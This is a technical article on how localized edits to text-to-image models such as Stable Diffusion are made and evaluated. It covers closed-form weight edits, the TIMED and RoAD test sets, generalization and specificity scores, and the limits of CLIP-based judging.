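# Measuring specificity, generalization and side effects of localized text-to-image edits

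## How a localized edit is made and what it must be tested for

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. What a model can draw, from the look of a Van Gogh painting to the face of a president, depends on its weights, the numbers its neural network learns in training. Model editing changes some of these weights after training, so that the model draws something differently from then on. A localized edit changes only a small part of the network, often a single layer, that researchers have identified as controlling the concept. People edit models mostly for practical reasons. An artist may want their style removed from the model, or a head of state may leave office, and retraining the whole model for such a change would be far too expensive. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) distinguish model editing from image editing, which alters a given picture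 and leaves the model unchanged.

Each weight helps draw many things. An edit can work perfectly on the prompt used to make it and still fail on a rewording, or change pictures that should stay the same. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) has a test set that includes an edit to make "a dog" produce a green dog. Presumably, this edit should also turn a bulldog green but leave a wolf unchanged. Checking this requires some knowledge of how the model produces a picture.

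### From prompt to picture

Most research on these edits uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available diffusion models. These models start with an array of random noise. A denoising network estimates the noise in the array, and the program removes some of it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 repeats this cycle 50 times by default. The final array is a compressed version of an image, which a decoder turns into pixels.

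The starting noise comes from a random number generator initialized with a number called the seed. The same prompt and seed give the same picture, while a new seed gives a different picture of the same description. Researchers can therefore hold the seed fixed and compare the unedited and edited models image by image. They also need many seeds per prompt, because a single result, such as one green dog, could be due to chance.

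A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, the token embedding. It then passes these vectors through layers of two alternating kinds. Self-attention layers add information from other tokens to each token's vector, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each vector separately with the same small network. By the end, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" includes information about the color, so it differs from the vector for "dog" in "a dog", a difference that several editing methods depend on.

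The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, so named because it first shrinks the image representation and then enlarges it again. Text meets image in its cross-attention layers. Each of these contains a key matrix and a value matrix, which multiply every token embedding to give that token a key and a value. Each location in the image supplies a query. The better a token's key matches the query, the more that token's value counts at that location:

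output = softmax(QKᵀ / √m) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values as rows, m is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. Loosely, keys govern where in the picture a word acts and values govern what it contributes. Both depend only on the text, so they stay the same at every denoising step and for every seed. Orgad and colleagues therefore chose to edit the key and value matrices. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the model's parameters.

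The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x comes from CLIP, a model with one encoder for text and one for images. CLIP's training pulled the embeddings of matching captions and images together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart, so the closeness of the two embeddings indicates how well a caption fits an image. This closeness is called the CLIP score, and the field also uses it to evaluate generated images. In CLIP's text encoder, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Every prompt ends with an end-of-sequence token, which, as Arad and colleagues point out, is the only one that can gather information from all the others. Similarly, the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in "Van Gogh") holds more information about the subject than the tokens before it.

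### Two routes from a site to an edit

Causal tracing, the older way of finding a site to edit, began with language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run they recorded all activations. In the corrupted run they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which usually made the model miss the right answer. They then repeated the corrupted run with one activation restored to its clean value. If "Seattle" became more probable again, that activation had carried the fact. Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Middle MLP layers accounted for most of the effect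 at that token.

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the procedure to Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the embedding of a phrase such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer followed the prompt, and then copied the activations of one layer from the clean model into the corrupted one. For U-Net layers, they did this at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if the CLIP score between the new picture and the original caption rose far enough. They set the threshold using human ratings of a small set of images, with ten prompts per attribute.

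The U-Net had many causal layers, which differed by attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, color or action, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network could restore only action. The text encoder had only one causal layer, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, and it mattered for every attribute examined. This differs from GPT-2 XL, where the causal sites are in the middle MLP layers, so a site found in one kind of model is a poor guide to another.

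Their editing method, DiffQuickFix, rewrites only that layer's output matrix, which multiplies the result of the attention step. The editor supplies pairs of captions, one naming the target concept and the other its replacement, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal. A formula then gives new weights that make the last subject token of the target caption produce the output that the replacement's token produced before the edit. This takes less than a second and needs no training images.

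In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that causal tracing identified no single decisive state in the text encoders of two newer generators, SD-XL (a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models) and DeepFloyd (which uses the text encoder T5 instead of CLIP). Their alternative, LocoGen, changes the prompt given to a few layers instead of damaging and repairing states. For example, most cross-attention layers receive the ordinary prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent ones receive "a painting". If the house loses its Van Gogh look, those few layers control the style.

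The search tests every run of m adjacent layers, which makes M − m + 1 candidates in a network with M cross-attention layers. For styles and objects, LocoGen picks the run whose images have the lowest average CLIP score with the original prompt. For facts, it picks the run with the highest score for the new answer. The researchers then choose the smallest m that works. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough, starting at layer 8 for style and layer 6 for objects and facts. In SD-XL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, the site was at layer 45 for style and facts and at layer 15 for objects. In DeepFloyd, the site varied with the prompt, from layer 6 for "The British Monarch" to layer 12 for "The President of the United States". Limiting the search to adjacent layers keeps it short but misses any concept that two distant layers control together.

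LocoEdit, the companion editing method, rewrites the key and value matrices only in the located layers. Like DiffQuickFix, it works on the embedding of the last subject token. This is probably why it failed on DeepFloyd, where the edited model produced meaningless images. DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, attends in both directions, so tokens after the subject also carry information about it, and editing one token leaves that information in place.

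Causal tracing finds layers whose activations are enough to restore a concept in a corrupted image, while LocoGen finds layers where changing the text input is enough to remove the concept. Neither method changes the model's weights, so whether those layers are also the best place to edit is a separate question.

Two other methods recur in this literature. TIME, by Orgad and colleagues, edits the key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers without searching for a specific place to edit. ReFACT, by Arad and colleagues, edits one MLP layer of the text encoder, which they chose by trying the layers in turn on validation prompts.

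### The formula behind the edits

TIME, DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit are closed-form edits: a formula gives the new weights directly, without training. They all use essentially the same one. Let W₀ be the original weight matrix and W the edited one. Let kᵢ be an input vector that comes from the old prompt, and vᵢ the output that the editor wants for it, with i running over all such pairs. The edit is the W that makes this sum as small as possible:

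Σᵢ ‖W kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ ‖W − W₀‖²

The double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries of a vector or matrix. The sum over i measures how far the old inputs still are from their new outputs. The rest is a penalty on changing the weights, and λ, a positive number that the editor picks, sets how heavily the penalty counts. Since the whole expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with exactly one solution:

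W = (λW₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) (λI + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, the raised T turns a column vector into a row, and the exponent −1 marks the matrix inverse, which always exists when λ is positive. TIME takes about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card to apply the formula to all 16 layers.

The definition of kᵢ depends on the method. In TIME and LocoEdit, kᵢ is a token embedding fed into cross-attention. In DiffQuickFix, it is the vector that the attention step passes to the output matrix. In all three, vᵢ is the output that the unedited matrix W₀ gives for the new prompt.

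To make dogs green, TIME pairs the tokens of "a dog" with the same tokens in "a green dog". The token "green" has no match and is left out, but the edit still carries the color because the vector for "dog" in the longer prompt already encodes it. After the edit, "dog" in a plain prompt gets roughly the key and value that "dog" after "green" used to get. TIME also adds pairs in which both prompts begin with "A photo of", "An image of" or "A picture of", so that the edit depends less on exact wording.

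Because the desired output comes from the unedited model, these edits can only redirect the model toward things it could already draw. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model drew the requested result from a text description and how well the edit succeeded. A failed edit may therefore reflect the generator's limits more than a flaw in the editing method.

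The role of λ is easiest to see with a single pair k and v. The formula then reduces to

W − W₀ = (v − W₀k) kᵀ / (λ + ‖k‖²)

and the output for k moves a fraction ‖k‖² / (λ + ‖k‖²) of the way from its old value to the new one. With a tiny λ it goes almost all the way, and with a huge λ it hardly moves. TIME normally uses 0.1 and LocoEdit 0.01. When Orgad and colleagues wanted professions to come out half male and half female, they had to tune λ for each one, from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". The same weight change also shifts the output for any other vector that overlaps with k, which helps the edit reach "a puppy" and also exposes "a cat" to it.

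ReFACT takes its formula from ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on their causal traces. The formula makes W map k exactly to v while disturbing existing associations as little as possible, as measured on a sample of inputs from Wikipedia text. Finding v is harder. ReFACT runs an optimization of up to two minutes to find a v that brings the encoder's representation of, for example, "The President of the United States" close to that of "Joe Biden" and away from those of "Donald Trump" and unrelated captions such as "A cat".

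*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can write thousands of facts at once. MEMIT relaxes the exact constraint into a sum of squared errors, much like the one above, but its solution replaces λI with a matrix estimated from a sample of the layer's usual inputs. Its penalty is therefore heaviest on changes that would affect common inputs. The penalty λ‖W − W₀‖² is less targeted, at least in theory, because it applies equally to changes in every direction, including directions that no real prompt uses.

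### Removing, updating, changing a default

The same formula serves quite different purposes, and a good result for one purpose can be a failure for another.

Some edits are meant to remove a concept. Basu, Zhao and colleagues removed the styles of painters such as Van Gogh and Monet, and characters such as R2D2 and Snoopy. The replacement is something generic, such as a robot for R2D2, and its exact look hardly matters as long as the original no longer appears. The central test uses prompts that name the concept explicitly.

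An edit that updates a fact must produce a specific new result, and usually other prompts must still be able to produce the old one. For example, after an edit that makes Joe Biden the president, Arad and colleagues still expect the prompt "Donald Trump" to produce an image of Donald Trump. Some edits in their data are instead meant to replace the old result entirely, such as one that makes apples look like avocados.

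Some edits target defaults, the details a model fills in when the prompt leaves them open. For example, roses come out red unless the user asks for another color. Editing a default should change the images for prompts that leave the detail open, but presumably not for prompts that specify it. Orgad and colleagues tested this for gender. After edits that pushed professions toward male figures, prompts for "a female" member of the profession still produced women in 99.7% of images, down from 100% before the edits. After edits toward female figures, prompts for a male member produced men in 88.4% of images, down from 94%.

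Turning dogs green changes a default, the color the model gives a dog when the prompt doesn't name one. The same computation could remove dogs if the editor chose a different second prompt. The prompt "a brown dog" should still produce a brown dog after the color edit, but no dog after the removal, so a test can't be scored until someone has decided which edit was intended.

### Efficacy, generalization and specificity

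The standard vocabulary for these tests comes from language-model editing. Meng and colleagues scored ROME on the edited statement, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. The MEMIT paper then explained the ideas using an edit that makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. The edit is effective if the model finds "baseball" more probable than "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It generalizes if the model also answers "baseball" when the prompt is reworded. It is specific if the model still gives basketball as the sport of Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson. Orgad and colleagues cite that paper as their source for the three concepts (they write "generality" for generalization) and apply them to images.

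Efficacy is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it. In the dog example, it is the share of images generated from "a dog", over many seeds, that show a green dog.

Generalization is how often the edit works on other prompts it should cover. Orgad and colleagues give as examples "a puppy", "an angry dog", "a bulldog", "a chihuahua" and "a pixel art of a dog". These mix changes of wording with changes of breed, mood and medium, and only some repeat the word "dog".

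Specificity is how often prompts outside the edit's intended scope give the same result as before. Here, those prompts are "a cat", "a bunny", "a hyena", "a fox" and "a wolf", and none of these animals should turn green.

None of these numbers means much alone. An unedited model has perfect specificity because nothing has changed, and a model that paints everything green would do very well on efficacy and generalization. Between these extremes, raising one number tends to lower another.

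The definitions also depend on a judgment about what an edit should change, which a formula cannot replace. When Orgad and colleagues edited a model to show more women for prompts about software developers, it also showed more women for prompts about CEOs. They call it debatable whether that is desirable. Evaluators who count it as generalization would score the same edited model differently from those who count it as a failure of specificity.

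Specificity is the most loosely defined of the three terms. Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on question answering, with a randomly chosen unrelated fact as the control. For an edit to Michael Jordan, Kobe Bryant is a much harder control, because his embedding presumably lies close to Jordan's. For the same reason, a wolf is a harder control than a teapot when the edit is to a similar animal. A high specificity score on unrelated prompts is therefore weak evidence that the edit leaves similar concepts unchanged.

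Testing an edit only on other animals misses unwanted changes to the edited animal itself. A green-dog edit could change the color of other animals, but it could also change other properties of dogs, such as their shape or pose. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), which still uses ROME and MEMIT as baselines, makes a similar distinction for language models, with separate tasks for subject specificity and relation specificity. Arad and colleagues found that a ReFACT edit that added glasses to a celebrity sometimes changed the whole face, which a test using only other people's names would not have caught.

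The MEMIT paper has a fourth requirement, fluency, which an edited model fails if it answers "baseball baseball baseball baseball". The counterpart for image generators is overall picture quality. The other requirements carry over less easily. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so researchers can directly compare the probabilities of "baseball" and "basketball". An image generator returns pixels, so a person or another model has to judge whether they show a dog and whether it is green.

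## Test prompts, baselines and summary scores

Researchers usually measure efficacy, generalization and specificity on one of two small test sets. Orgad and colleagues made the first, TIMED (short for TIME Dataset), to test their own editing method. Its edits mostly change single attributes such as color. Arad and colleagues also wanted to replace whole people and objects, so they later made RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset. Both groups use CLIP to judge the results and follow almost the same procedure.

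### From one edit to a percentage

A TIMED entry starts with a source prompt that leaves a detail unspecified and a destination prompt that specifies it. A RoAD entry starts with a prompt, its old result and its new result. The researchers also gave each entry five positive prompts, whose images the edit should change, and five negative prompts, whose images it should not affect.

| | TIMED | RoAD |
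|---|---|---|
| Edit | "A dog" becomes "A green dog" | "The Prince of Wales" changes from Prince Charles to Prince William |
| Positive prompts | A bulldog; A chihuahua; A puppy; An angry dog; A dog in pixel art | The Prince of Wales in the park; the same in a carriage; greeting the people; standing on the balcony; Heir apparent to the British throne |
| Negative prompts | A cat; A bunny; A hyena; A fox; A wolf | Prince Charles; The Queen; Prince Harry; Duke of Edinburgh; Duchess of Cambridge |

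Each test prompt has two captions, one for the old result and one for the new. For "a puppy", the captions are "a puppy" and "a green puppy", and for "a cat", they are "a cat" and "a green cat". In RoAD, the captions for "The Prince of Wales in the park" are "Prince Charles in the park" and "Prince William in the park". The negative prompt "Prince Harry" has the captions "Prince Harry" and "Prince William".

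To run the test, the researcher applies one edit to a fresh copy of the model and generates images from all eleven prompts. Orgad and colleagues used 24 seeds per prompt, and Arad and colleagues used 25. CLIP then compares each image with its two captions, and the caption with the higher CLIP score wins. This is a forced choice, because CLIP can't reject both captions. As formulas:

generalization = (1/|P|) Σ [CLIP(x, new caption) > CLIP(x, old caption)], summed over the images x in P

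specificity = (1/|N|) Σ [CLIP(x, old caption) > CLIP(x, new caption)], summed over the images x in N

P is the set of images from positive prompts, and N is the set from negative prompts. The square bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Efficacy uses the same formula as generalization, applied to images from the prompt used to make the edit. The researcher then restores the original weights and moves to the next entry. With 24 seeds, each entry requires 264 images.

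The negative prompt "Prince Charles" is demanding because the edit must remove the link between the title and Charles while leaving the model able to generate his face. Only role edits allow this test, since an appearance edit is meant to replace the old result entirely.

RoAD has 100 entries, 90 for testing and 10 for tuning. Arad and colleagues list 46 role edits and 64 appearance edits, which add up to 110. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts 41 roles and 49 appearances among the 90 test entries, so the 64 is probably a misprint for 54.

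### Baseline and oracle

Two reference scores come from the unedited model. The baseline uses every prompt as written and measures how often an image passes without an edit. The oracle uses positive prompts that include the desired result ("a green puppy" instead of "a puppy") and leaves the negative prompts unchanged. It measures how well the generator and the judge do when a user asks for the new result directly.

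Orgad and colleagues report an efficacy of 10.50% for the baseline, so about one in ten of the unedited model's images counts as edited. Some of these images may really show the new attribute, since the model doesn't always produce the default, and others are presumably errors by CLIP. The baseline and the oracle have the same specificity, 90.13%, because both use the same images for the negative prompts. An unedited model is perfectly specific by definition but scores about ten points below 100% on this test, so an edited model's specificity should be compared with 90% rather than 100%.

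Orgad and colleagues describe the oracle as an upper bound for edits based on text, but a method can score slightly above it. On TIMED, ReFACT reached an efficacy of 98.19% and the oracle 97.04%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

### The main results

All scores in the table are percentages. Orgad and colleagues produced the first three rows using the CLIP model ViT-B/32 as the judge. Arad and colleagues produced the rest using ViT-G/14, a larger CLIP model trained by the research group LAION.

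| Test set and judge | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED, ViT-B/32 | Baseline | 10.50 | 12.33 | 90.13 |
| | Oracle | 98.08 | 94.72 | 90.13 |
| | TIME | 88.10 | 69.04 | 68.34 |
| TIMED, ViT-G/14 | Baseline | 4.27 | 6.21 | 95.68 |
| | Oracle | 97.04 | 93.26 | 95.68 |
| | TIME | 83.23 | 64.08 | 75.95 |
| | ReFACT | 98.19 | 88.02 | 79.18 |
| RoAD, ViT-G/14 | Baseline | 1.15 | 3.76 | 99.36 |
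| | Oracle | 98.13 | 96.68 | 99.36 |
| | TIME | 52.18 | 42.74 | 75.36 |
| | ReFACT | 93.38 | 86.80 | 95.44 |

TIME usually works on the prompt used to make the edit. The edit carries over to about two thirds of the related images and lowers specificity by about 22 points. ReFACT does better than TIME on every score in both test sets. On TIMED, it leads by 24 points on generalization and 3 points on specificity.

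The RoAD comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs tokens that both prompts share, and "apple" and "avocado" share none. Arad and colleagues therefore had to adapt it. For roles, they used a destination prompt such as "Joe Biden as the President of the United States". For appearances, they edited only the padding, the filler tokens that follow a short prompt. They also tried two variants closer to ReFACT's design, but these scored worse overall on the tuning entries. The low RoAD scores mostly show that TIME doesn't suit this kind of edit, and they are little evidence of how it handles edits of a single attribute.

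TIME's own scores on TIMED also differ between the two groups, with efficacy five points lower and specificity almost eight points higher in the second, most likely because of the judge. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reran TIME with ViT-B/32 and got 87.17%, 69.93% and 66.49%, all within two points of the original figures.

The reference scores can absorb part of this difference. One can express a result as the share of the distance from baseline to oracle that the edit covers:

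(score − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

After this correction, TIME's generalization is 69% with the smaller judge and 66% with the larger one, which narrows the gap between the judges from five points to about two. Specificity can't be corrected this way because its baseline and oracle scores are equal.

Orgad and colleagues report a standard deviation of two to three points for each of TIME's scores. This measures variation between seeds on the same entries. It leaves out variation between entries, which matters more to someone planning a new edit. A generalization score of 69% could mean that most edits generalize fairly well, or that about two thirds generalize perfectly and the rest not at all.

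### Dropping the entries that the model can't draw

TIMED has 147 test entries, but the scores above from Orgad and colleagues cover only 104. Before testing, they used the unedited model to generate 24 images from the destination text of each positive prompt. They dropped an entry if CLIP assigned fewer than 80% of its images to the destination caption. This removed 43 entries, or 29% of the test set.

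The filter is reasonable because failures on these entries would come from the generator, but it also raises the scores. The oracle's generalization of 94.72% is high partly because the filter removed every entry below 80%. TIME's success correlates with the oracle's at 0.73, so TIME would probably have done worst on the dropped entries. The 69% figure therefore describes edits toward things that Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws reliably. To check whether it applies to a new edit, a reader can first prompt the unedited model with an explicit description of the result.

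Because the filter also uses CLIP, it can drop an entry when the model generates the right image but CLIP fails to recognize it. The filter doesn't distinguish this from a failure by the model. It also doesn't check the negative prompts, so it keeps some entries where CLIP misjudges the unedited model's images of neighboring concepts.

The list of 104 entries was filtered for one generator. Orgad and colleagues also published the full set so that others could filter it for their own models. He, Zhang and Zhao describe TIMED as a set of 104 entries and use it for SD-XL too. The oracle's generalization on SD-XL was 95.23%, so reusing the filtered list seems to have done little harm, although it may leave out edits that the larger model could handle.

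### Hand-picked prompts

People chose the positive and negative prompts in both test sets, and that choice affects the scores as much as the editing method does. With the same judge, ReFACT's specificity is 79.18% on TIMED and 95.44% on RoAD. ReFACT may be more precise when it edits people and whole objects, but the tests also differ in difficulty. On TIMED, an image generated from "a cat" fails if a green tint brings it closer to "a green cat". On RoAD, an image generated from "Prince Harry" fails only if it looks more like Prince William, so an edit could distort Harry's face considerably and still pass. Finding out how much each explanation contributes to the 16-point gap would require running both kinds of negative prompt on the same edits.

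The positive prompts have a similar problem. Four of the five for the Prince of Wales repeat the edited phrase and add a setting, and only "Heir apparent to the British throne" rewords it. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built their own test set in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing* partly because of this lack of rewordings.

He, Zhang and Zhao object to the prompts in TIMED on other grounds. Some edits are ambiguous, such as "subway" to "subway pizza", because a Subway pizza is hard to tell from any other pizza. Some are surreal, such as blue bananas. Others conflict when a researcher applies many edits to one model in sequence. If an earlier edit has made pedestals wooden, "a pedestal" is no longer a fair negative prompt for an edit to plinths. They list 27 edits they removed as unsuitable, including "a dog" to "a green dog". The removals seem to apply only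 to sequential editing, since they raise these objections while discussing it, but they don't say so.

The EmbEdit paper also dropped "puppy" as a positive prompt for "dog", arguing that the two words differ in meaning. This favors EmbEdit, which changes only the stored vector for the edited word. A prompt without the word "dog" produces exactly the same picture as before the edit, so EmbEdit would always fail the puppy test. Whether an edit to dogs should also change puppies is debatable, but the answer shouldn't depend on which method is being tested.

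### Harmonic and geometric means

An editing method's settings are easier to tune with one score than with two, so both groups combine generalization (G) and specificity (S) into a mean. Orgad and colleagues use the harmonic mean, 2GS/(G + S). Arad and colleagues use the geometric mean, √(GS), and call it F1, a name that normally refers to a harmonic mean. Both means penalize an imbalance between the two scores, and the harmonic mean penalizes it more.

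The next table applies them to real results. The first three rows come from the eight TIMED entries that Orgad and colleagues set aside for tuning. The last row is Arad and colleagues' baseline on TIMED.

| Model | G | S | Ordinary average | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, chosen setting | 67.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| TIME, very cautious setting (λ = 100,000, value matrices only) | 21.4 | 80.8 | 51.1 | 41.6 | 33.8 |
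| Text encoder after fine-tuning (weight decay 100) | 73.9 | 20.6 | 47.2 | 39.0 | 32.3 |
| Unedited model | 6.2 | 95.7 | 50.9 | 24.4 | 11.7 |

An arithmetic mean would be a poor choice because it gives an unedited model 50.9, level with a cautious edit. The harmonic mean lowers the unedited model's score to 11.7, but the geometric mean still gives it 24.4, so a weak edit with an "F1" of 24 scores no better than no edit.

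The cautious edit in the second row hardly spreads beyond its own prompt, while fine-tuning, in the third row, spreads the change to almost everything. Yet they are less than three points apart on either mean. A company removing a harmful default might accept an edit that spreads too far, but an artist concerned about neighboring artists' styles would not, so the generalization and specificity scores both need to appear next to the mean. Orgad and colleagues call the harmonic mean a heuristic and expect other applications to tune differently.

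The two means can also rank two edits differently. Suppose one edit scores 40% on generalization and 90% on specificity, and another scores 58% on both. The first has the higher geometric mean (60.0% against 58.0%), but the second has the higher harmonic mean (58.0% against 55.4%).

In the tuning of ReFACT, the geometric and harmonic means favored different layers of the text encoder. On the TIMED tuning entries, layer 9 scored 77.1% for generalization and 86.6% for specificity, and layer 10 scored 80.1% and 83.2%. Layer 9 had the higher geometric mean (81.71 to 81.64), and Arad and colleagues edited that layer, but layer 10 had the higher harmonic mean (81.62 to 81.57). These margins are meaningless with so few entries. Efficacy, which neither mean includes, differed much more, at 94.5% for layer 9 and 99.0% for layer 10.

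### Average CLIP scores in localization research

Researchers who try to find where a model stores a concept often report much less than this. To test DiffQuickFix, Basu and colleagues measured the average CLIP score between the edited model's images and the removed concept, and counted a lower score as a better edit. For outdated facts, such as who is president of the United States, the average score with the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score with the new answer rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

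These four scores are more informative together than the fall in the old answer's score alone. Before the edit, images of the old answer scored 0.22 against the new one, so a mismatch scores roughly 0.22. After the edit, the images scored 0.23 against the old answer, so the old president has probably gone from most of them. When an edit removes a style or object, there is no new answer to compare with, so the reader can't tell how far the score should fall.

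An average also doesn't show how many images changed. A fall of 0.05 could come from a small shift in every image or from a large shift in half of them, with the other half still showing the old concept. Someone who has to keep a copyrighted character out of a product needs to know which happened, and the share of successful images would show this directly.

DiffQuickFix has no specificity score of this kind either. Basu and colleagues use example images to show that removing Van Gogh's style leaves Monet's intact. The images show that the edited model can still produce a convincing Monet, but not how often it does or whether the edit did more damage to other painters' styles. TIMED and RoAD have weaknesses, but their negative prompts are fixed in advance and their scores include every seed.

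### Scores since 2025

EmbEdit, by He, Zhang and Zhao, has the newest scores on both test sets. They evaluated their images with ViT-B/32, as Orgad and colleagues did, and reran the older methods for comparison. For the TIMED rows below, they restored the model after each edit, while for the RoAD rows they let the edits accumulate in one model.

| Test | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
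|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | TIME | 87.17 | 69.93 | 66.49 |
| | EmbEdit | 93.18 | 82.74 | 77.09 |
| TIMED, SD-XL | TIME | 81.01 | 51.43 | 79.35 |
| | EmbEdit | 92.86 | 77.86 | 87.71 |
| RoAD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ReFACT | 92.26 | 83.51 | 80.40 |
| | EmbEdit | 91.19 | 82.44 | 88.18 |

EmbEdit clearly beats TIME, though its results against ReFACT are mixed. He, Zhang and Zhao write that EmbEdit wins on all three RoAD scores, but in their results it leads only on specificity, by almost eight points. ReFACT is about one point ahead on efficacy and generalization, which is less than the variation between seeds.

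It is harder to name the best method for single edits on TIMED. ReFACT's published scores (98.19%, 88.02% and 79.18%) are all higher than EmbEdit's, but they come from a different judge. Both methods were also compared with TIME, which can serve as a common reference. ReFACT scored 24 points higher than TIME on generalization and 3 points higher on specificity, while EmbEdit scored 13 and 11 points higher. This suggests that ReFACT generalizes edits better and EmbEdit affects unrelated content less, though a direct comparison using one judge would be more reliable.

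Besides ranking methods, researchers have used RoAD to test whether edits survive later fine-tuning. He, Liu and colleagues did this for ReFACT's edits, fine-tuning on 1,220 captioned anime images. Efficacy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was still between 82% and 84% after fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains small additional matrices, and between 75% and 82% with a variant called DoRA.

The newest benchmark, from Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses little of the older protocol. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* edits models that produce both text and images, and tests whether a fact changed in the text also changes in the pictures. The benchmark has 2,971 edit subjects and scores images with a model that answers questions about them, instead of CLIP's forced choice. It excludes edits whose results wouldn't be visible in a picture, whereas Orgad and colleagues excluded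 edits whose results the generator couldn't draw. Without further help at generation time, the best combination of model and editing method put the new fact into 18.5% of images.

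## CLIP scores as the judge

Most researchers who test localized edits use CLIP to judge the images, but they use its scores differently. Basu and colleagues average them over many images, Orgad and colleagues compare the scores of two captions, and Gu and colleagues require each image to reach a minimum score. With the same generator and CLIP model, the published efficacy of ReFACT on RoAD is 93% under one rule and 39% under another.

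### The score and its scale

CLIP turns an image into a vector x and a caption into a vector t. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, t) = x · t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖)

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed this cosine as a way to grade image captions. They set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(x, t), 0)

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but they never saw a negative one, and most values fell between 0 and about 0.4. The factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. The software that Arad and colleagues used to measure overall image quality multiplies by 100 instead, according to its documentation, Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*. A cosine of 0.28 can therefore be reported as 0.28, 0.70 or 28.

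The scale also depends on the CLIP model, so a score of 0.30 could be good with one model and poor with another. Three groups scored the same unedited generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, on captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. Orgad and colleagues report an average of 31.24, Arad and colleagues 26.50 and Gu and colleagues 0.426. With the first two divided by 100, the highest is still 60% above the lowest. The groups sampled different captions, but most of the gap probably comes from the CLIP models, since Arad and colleagues used a ViT-L/14 here and Gu and colleagues the larger ViT-G/14.

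Hessel and colleagues had good evidence that CLIPScore tracks human judgment, at least for photographs. When people graded captions from 1 to 4, CLIPScore correlated with their grades better than any earlier metric in the comparison. When raters chose between two human-written captions, one of them wrong for the image, CLIPScore matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time. When both captions were correct, agreement fell to 56.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a harder test, the wrong caption differed from the right one by a single noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore scored the right one higher 87.2% of the time.

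So CLIP is good at detecting that a caption belongs to a different picture and fairly good at detecting a wrong object, but poor at ranking two captions that both fit. None of these tests used generated images in which a concept had partly disappeared, which evaluators of edits often have to judge.

### Averages that should fall or rise

The simplest use of the score is to compare its average before and after the edit. DiffQuickFix's president edit, for example, lowered the average score with the old answer from 0.28 to 0.23. Basu and colleagues also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the average score with the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

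The president scores are too coarse to give a precise share of images that still show the old president. Suppose that a picture of him scores 0.28 with his name and a picture of anyone else scores 0.22. An average of 0.23 then means that about one image in six still shows him. But Basu and colleagues give only two decimals, and rounding alone allows any share from zero to a third.

They also used average scores for neighboring concepts. They edited the model on one of ten concepts, such as Van Gogh, then generated images of the other nine and scored them against their full captions. The averages hardly changed. This result is encouraging, but the test is not very sensitive, because a caption such as "a painting of a city in the style of Monet" mentions a city as well as a style. If the edit spoiled only the style, the image would still get most of its score from the city.

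### What a forced choice leaves out

TIMED and RoAD avoid the problem of scale by comparing two captions for the same image. A little algebra shows what this comparison measures. If all vectors have length 1, the difference between the two scores is

cos(x, t_new) − cos(x, t_old) = x · (t_new − t_old)

and the image counts as edited if the result is positive. Only the part of the image vector that lies along the line between the two captions matters, and everything else cancels.

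This is useful when an edit changes one attribute. Both "a puppy" and "a green puppy" mention a puppy, so the difference between their scores depends mostly on the color. The evaluator also doesn't need to know what a good score is for a given CLIP model.

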